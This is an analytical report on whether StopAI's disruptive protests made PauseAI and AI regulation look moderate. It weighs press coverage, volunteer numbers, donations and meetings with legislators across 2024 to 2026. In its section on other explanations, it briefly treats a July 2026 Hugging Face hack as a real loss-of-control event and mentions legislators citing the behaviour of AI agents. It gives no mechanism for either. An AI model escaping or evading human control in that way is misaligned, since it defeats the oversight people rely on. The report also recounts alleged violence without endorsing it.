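The events of November did taint PauseAI. The man involved was StopAI's co-founder, and the alleged assault grew out of a quarrel over StopAI's money, but PauseAI was drawn in because of its past with him. PauseAI US was losing control of its reputation because of something that had allegedly happened inside another group, which is how a negative radical flank effect begins.

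April was different, as the two men's known ties to the groups show:

| | Sam Kirchner | Daniel Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to PauseAI | Helped organise one protest with PauseAI US in 2024; Elmore says she expelled him | About two years on the public Discord server, with 34 messages and one warning |
| Tie to StopAI | Co-founder, expelled in November 2025 | An introduction and a question about violence on its forum |
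| Had either group warned the police about him? | Yes, StopAI | No |
| Latest known position | Missing; wanted for failing to appear in court | In custody when last reported; pleaded not guilty to the state charges |

Moreno-Gama had been tied to PauseAI for longer than to StopAI. If StopAI had never existed, reporters would still have found his messages on PauseAI's server, and PauseAI would still have had to publish a statement. StopAI affected the coverage mainly through its earlier lockdown and chained doors, which let journalists write about a pattern when they might otherwise have written about one disturbed young man.

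Moreno-Gama also acted for no group, so the attack was not the work of a radical flank as researchers use the term. It could have had the same effect on PauseAI even if StopAI had spent the previous year only lobbying Congress. Blaming StopAI for the April attack would overstate the harm it has done to PauseAI. It would also encourage PauseAI to think that keeping its distance from StopAI could prevent another such scandal, although the connection reporters found was on PauseAI's own server.

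## Has StopAI made PauseAI and AI regulation look moderate?

StopAI has probably not made PauseAI or AI regulation look much more moderate. PauseAI grew quickly in 2026 and met dozens of legislators, but its biggest gains followed frightening news about AI, and several came in countries where StopAI has never held a blockade. Few journalists have compared the two groups in PauseAI's favour, and no politician seems to have done so.

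### Why a fringe group might help

People who expect StopAI to help are usually thinking of the Overton window. Politicians judge a proposal partly by what else people are asking for. If StopAI wants governments to destroy every model above GPT-4's level, PauseAI's treaty can look like the middle position, and a law requiring safety reports can look like the cautious one.

Simpson and colleagues' experiments support this version of the argument least, because it depends on StopAI's demands rather than its tactics. If StopAI helps PauseAI, it is more likely because officials who have read about the padlock would rather deal with campaigners who make appointments.

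A radical group can also help by frightening people into supporting a milder one. Da Rui and Fournes make roughly this appeal to donors, warning that if nobody organises the public's worry about AI, it will find "more diffuse or more hostile outlets", which could make concern about AI safety "socially radioactive". A donor who gave to PauseAI for that reason would be giving because of the radicals, although the post doesn't name StopAI.

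StopAI may also have helped PauseAI by giving its impatient members another group to join. In May 2024, before StopAI had blocked anything, PauseAI's members were discussing on Discord whether sit-ins would be too disruptive. One answered "Probably not", according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). PauseAI's leaders said they were not considering sit-ins for now. Once StopAI existed, people who wanted to hold sit-ins could join it, and PauseAI could more easily keep its members to lawful protest.

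But PauseAI saw itself as moderate even without StopAI as a comparison. In the same article, one of its leaders called its tactics "very moderate" and hoped it would be "the moderate base" for other organisations in the field.

PauseAI US also creates a contrast of its own. At its April 2026 conference in Washington, it told volunteers to begin by asking congressional offices to support a global treaty and speak publicly about extinction. They could then offer the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as a compromise. An aide who has just heard a request for a worldwide halt may find the bill modest, even without knowing about StopAI.

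### Has the public heard of StopAI?

News reports about the two groups don't cite any poll that asks about StopAI by name, so we have to judge how well known it is from press coverage. Gazetteer SF called StopAI's media attention "scattered" and said that it focused on the bigger protests by individual members. A reader may remember that someone served Altman with a subpoena on a stage, or that a retired professor went to jail, without knowing that either was connected to StopAI.

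The Guardian's October 2026 report on direct action against AI companies, which Formosa Deportiva reposted, did not help such readers. It mentioned Wynd Kaufmyn's jailing and described what she had done at OpenAI's door, but never named StopAI, which is known for direct action.

Its main subject was Pull The Plug, the British group that disrupts industry events. In September a member climbed on a chair at a London conference and said that the men in charge of AI were at best incompetent. A clip of this got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it. No StopAI protest is known to have spread that widely online. Pull The Plug is probably better known than StopAI in Britain, where PauseAI has held its largest marches.

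### Do people tell the groups apart?

Goldman and Morgan both explained that StopAI's founders wanted to use direct action, which PauseAI doesn't allow, so anyone who read either article to the end could tell the groups apart. But neither journalist wrote that this made PauseAI the more sensible choice, and Goldman's headline had already cast suspicion on both groups.

The Guardian report came closest to making PauseAI look responsible by contrast, but the contrast was with Pull The Plug, not StopAI. The newspaper said that other AI campaigns had rejected Pull The Plug's tactics, and quoted Fournes calling such direct action "extremely counterproductive". He predicted "an immune response" from society and said that AI companies would use the protesters' behaviour to turn the public against the whole movement.

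Fournes's remarks also seem to conflict with a post he co-wrote a few months earlier, which described a useful role for radical activists. He may think that radicals help by demanding more and do damage by disrupting events. If so, the experiments suggest the opposite. But their participants never heard from a company trying to blame the moderates for the radicals' behaviour, which is the danger he had in mind.

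Some coverage blurs the differences between the groups' demands. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian retelling of the Guardian's story, described Pull The Plug as fighting to ban AI. According to Pull The Plug's *About Us*, the group is not anti-AI and wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies that would make binding decisions about AI. That is a milder demand than PauseAI's. The group's name may have misled the Croatian writer, or the writer may have assumed that people who interrupt dinners want something extreme.

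Allies confuse people as well. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) encouraged readers to find groups organising nonviolent direct action, then listed several organisations, including PauseAI and Pull The Plug. A reader who followed this advice might turn up at a PauseAI meeting expecting to plan a blockade. PauseAI can ask journalists for a correction, but it has less control over allies who mean to praise it.

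There is almost no evidence on whether StopAI has had this effect on legislators. One participant in the Washington conference described staff asking how soon dangerous AI might arrive and how PauseAI dealt with the AI companies. The participant doesn't mention anyone asking about StopAI, even though the conference took place just after the attack on Altman's home. But the participant attended only a few of the meetings, and congressional staff are usually too polite to ask visitors whether they belong to StopAI.

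### PauseAI's growth

About 20 people came to PauseAI's protest in London in May 2024, ReadWrite reported. A protest there in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. About 300 marched in February 2026, by Transformer's estimate, and hundreds marched again in November, Yeni Şafak reported.

Pull The Plug helped PauseAI organise the February march and counted 500 people over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. The organisers also cited the support of Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend. Many of the marchers were worried about water, jobs or the theft of artists' work. PauseAI did gain here from a group with more radical tactics, but it gained because Pull The Plug brought people to the march, which has little to do with looking moderate by comparison.

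Yeni Şafak named only Pause AI UK as an organiser of the November march. If the group had no partners, drawing hundreds of people was a bigger achievement than its February march. But "hundreds" could be more or fewer than 300, so turnout may not have grown since February. The marchers who spoke to reporters wanted a halt because they feared superintelligence. One admitted that this fear sounded like science fiction, but said that many experts were giving the same warning.

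PauseAI's organisation has grown more steadily than its protest turnout. PauseAI reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries about two years after its founding, and it was in 17 countries by October 2026. Far fewer people do regular work for it. *One year of PauseAI UK* counted about 20 volunteers in Britain who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably come to events.

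Around June 2026, da Rui and Fournes reported that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, or a little under 50 a week. Sign-ups doubled after the Hugging Face hack and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, roughly 15 times the June rate. StopAI is not known to have done anything that week that could explain the increase.

Some of the new activists have explained why they joined. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at Leicester, became interested in extending human life, then decided that AI might end human life first. She paused her degree to volunteer for PauseAI and helped to organise its emergency protest after Coxon resigned, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined Pull The Plug because of the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's warning. She had never taken direct action before, but was soon filming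 a protest at a hotel dinner.

The same news led Rehman to a lawful protest and Emma to a disruptive one. Moderate and radical groups will therefore tend to grow at the same time even if neither affects the other, which makes it harder to credit the radicals with PauseAI's growth.

A campaign with no obvious connection to StopAI also grew quickly. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity better known for defending green belt land, grew its supporter list from 400 to 4,000 as it opposed data centres. The charity had local building plans to fight, which PauseAI lacks, but its growth shows that a group working on AI could attract many supporters without a radical group alongside it.

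PauseAI had already expected something like this. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes growth as likely to be "a function of AI capabilities", because more people notice the danger as the systems improve. PauseAI has an interest in that explanation, since it gives donors reason to expect the group's audience to keep growing, but the 2026 figures fit it well.

Polls on AI don't show a clear change that could be credited to StopAI. Support for restricting superintelligence was a little under two-thirds in both a 2023 poll cited by a StopAI organiser and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll. The questions were different, so the similar percentages don't prove that opinion stayed the same. But the 2023 poll shows that a majority already wanted strong limits on superintelligence before StopAI existed, so StopAI had little need to make that view respectable.

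*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, lists Pause AI among its supporters, alongside more conventional groups such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Four months after the OpenAI lockdown, unions and Christian leaders were evidently still willing to appear beside PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's main funder, is also on the list, which may explain PauseAI's inclusion better than any contrast with StopAI does.

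### Has PauseAI gained money?

There is little sign that donors alarmed by StopAI are giving more to PauseAI, as they would be if the pattern Haines saw in the civil rights movement held for AI. PauseAI spent under $600,000 in its first three years, and in June 2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that its money would run out in October. The group needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned.

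PauseAI US is also small. Elmore budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, and the organisation had three employees in 2026. In late November, Gates (2026) still described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Vael Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and was appealing for money on behalf of many.

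The Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI was announced some time after StopAI padlocked OpenAI's doors, so the blockade could have made PauseAI more appealing to the institute. But the institute had itself called for a pause in 2023, so it probably would have supported PauseAI anyway. Not all donors prefer lawful groups, either. An anonymous funder who works in the AI industry is backing Pull The Plug.

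### Meetings with legislators

PauseAI's best-documented political access is in Europe. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the European Parliament, co-hosted its February 2026 conference there, and Stuart Russell was the main speaker. Eight members attended, and the panellists came from four political families. Da Rui and Fournes say the event led Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators of the EU's AI Act, to suggest adding conditional restrictions on development to the code of practice for general-purpose AI. That would be a step towards PauseAI's position.

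PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its call for "red lines" on AI. In Britain, 60 policymakers signed PauseAI's open letter to Demis Hassabis. The Bundestag members probably did not have StopAI's blockades in mind, since all the known ones were in San Francisco.

Volunteers' accounts suggest that they can often get access to politicians just by asking. One founder of PauseAI Australia recalled a politician's staff saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending one letter. Saskia Bricmont, who told the Brussels conference that she agreed with PauseAI, wanted more public support before acting. A larger lawful movement would give her that support, but a more radical one might not.

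The American evidence would be more useful, because StopAI operates in the US. Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people at the April conference. One participant found the meetings hard to read but thought they had gone fairly well. An employee later said the organisation's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Without a count from before StopAI's blockades, we can't tell whether StopAI made congressional offices more willing to meet PauseAI US.

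Some people who might have helped PauseAI US in Washington have complained of an obstacle other than StopAI. A critic whom Elmore had repeatedly attacked online wrote that her attacks made it hard for others in AI safety to work with her organisation. He said her targets included staff of a group with some of the field's best advocates in Congress.

No sponsor of an AI law seems to have named either PauseAI or StopAI as a reason for acting. The American state legislators who defended their laws in September cited the behaviour of AI agents. PauseAI has claimed a small part in one earlier victory, when its volunteers and others urged senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, a majority so large that PauseAI's letters and StopAI's blockades probably did not decide the result.

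### Other explanations for the change in 2026

The July hack of Hugging Face is the strongest rival explanation, because after it people no longer needed thought experiments to imagine a loss of control. Joseph Miller of Pause AI UK noticed the change that autumn while handing out leaflets in Brixton. He called it "the easiest flyering we've ever done", with people stopping to talk every few minutes.

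By August, researchers at leading AI laboratories had also signed a warning letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Bernie Sanders was calling for a pause. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, coordination among the companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation.

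By June, Anthropic had already said publicly that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development. A politician who wants to sound reasonable about slowing AI can quote a company that builds these systems, so comparing a pause with StopAI's permanent ban adds very little.

The companies' requests may even make PauseAI look more radical. Amodei wants to slow the race but keep developing AI, which is much less than PauseAI demands. Officials can now hear criticism of the AI race from the head of an AI company, so they may see less need to meet people who organise marches. But PauseAI no longer has to explain why anyone would want to slow down.

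StopAI had its best chance to help in 2024 and early 2025, when a pause sounded stranger than it does now and a more extreme group might have made it sound more moderate. But few people had heard of StopAI then. By August 2026, when Kaufmyn's jailing brought it attention abroad, far better-known people were saying much the same thing as PauseAI.

Fear of military AI was another influence. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described a small crowd outside OpenAI in early 2026 chanting against robot wars and surveillance. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated the headlines in the week of the London march, but the marchers Transformer asked about it had not been following it. The dispute therefore seems a better explanation for protests in San Francisco than for PauseAI's turnout in London.

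The politics of regulation changed more because of money and voters than because of StopAI. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to oppose AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from donors such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, by October 2026 the fund was reporting no new donations for the last quarter, funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections, and the electorate wanted AI regulation. A candidate could see an advantage in supporting a safety law without having heard of PauseAI, let alone StopAI.

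### StopAI is no longer the only radical group

The students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office building on 10 August 2026 came from a separate campaign. Wilkins reported that the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the protest. More than 30 activists took part, and police arrested 13 for unlawful entry. The protesters' banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and one sign accused OpenAI of buying a senator. It was one of many protests in over 20 states that month urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

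Sunrise had already protested outside Altman's house over his support for Trump's budget bill, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Sunrise uses civil disobedience, as StopAI does, but it wants to reduce the companies' political power. One organiser, Raya Gupta, talked about jobs, drinking water and elections. A congressional aide in Washington was more likely to hear about this occupation than about StopAI's protest at a door in San Francisco. The occupation might make a polite visitor from PauseAI US look moderate, but the visitor would be asking for something quite different from what Sunrise wants.

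Pull The Plug looks more useful to PauseAI than StopAI does, based on the climate experiment. In that experiment, radical tactics seemed to help the moderates more when the radical group's goals were mild, although chance could explain the difference. Pull The Plug combines disruptive tactics with a mild demand. It is also in London, where PauseAI is strong, and it has been trying to grow. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, published by Pull The Plug, called people to a national demonstration on 5 December 2026. But PauseAI organised a march with Pull The Plug in February, which makes it harder for the public to see them as opposites.

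Other people have gone much further than PauseAI or StopAI. The Guardian reported that far-left or anarchist groups had claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Mauro Lubrano, now at Leiden University, thought it quite likely that anti-AI violence would become more prominent. StopAI's sit-ins look restrained by comparison. A politician who wants to point to a dangerous fringe has more frightening examples than StopAI, and may not distinguish PauseAI from any of them.

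Established organisations are now willing to demand a temporary halt to AI development. On 20 October, activists held "Freeze AI Now" rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses, calling for a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The organiser, Irreplaceable, began in August, and its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions.

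Only about two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally. StopAI has been most active in that city, so if its blockades had made a lawful call for a freeze more attractive, the effect should have been visible there. But turnout on a working Tuesday is a poor measure of opinion. Irreplaceable also seems to have arrived at a demand like PauseAI's by listening to people's anger about AI, and nothing in its stated aims suggests it wanted to offer a calmer alternative to StopAI.

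### What the timing can and cannot show

| Period | StopAI | Other events | PauseAI at the time or soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to February 2025 | Four blockades at OpenAI | | A few dozen protesters in London in summer 2025 |
| November 2025 | Subpoena for Altman; lockdown over Kirchner | | About 300 marchers in London and eight members at the Brussels conference in February 2026 |
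| June 2026 | Kaufmyn's conviction | Anthropic had endorsed having the option to pause | About 200 volunteer applications a month |
| July and August 2026 | Kaufmyn's jailing | Hugging Face hack; researchers' letter | Sign-ups double to about 100 a week |
| September 2026 | No known blockade | Coxon's resignation; Amodei's essay | 681 sign-ups in one week |

The blockades of 2024 and 2025 had no visible effect on PauseAI's numbers. The February 2026 gains came three months after the month when StopAI got the most coverage, but organisers had probably been planning the march and the conference for some time, and the attention in November was mostly negative. Kaufmyn was jailed while sign-ups were doubling, so the jailing may have contributed.

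Still, StopAI's contribution can't have been large compared with that of the news. The doubling added about 50 volunteers a week. Even if Kaufmyn's jailing had caused all of that increase, and the hack none, it would have been less than a tenth of the further increase in Coxon's week.

This comparison covers only volunteers, who are easier to count than officials or donors. Opinions can also take months to change, and Kaufmyn's week in jail may matter to someone who first hears of PauseAI next year. The dates are also not enough to show how fast PauseAI would have grown without StopAI. It might have grown a little more slowly, or faster if its leaders had spent less time explaining that the two groups were separate.

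PauseAI could learn more than the dates show by asking new volunteers what prompted them to join and whether they had heard of StopAI. The answers would still leave out anyone StopAI had discouraged from joining, because those people would not be asked.
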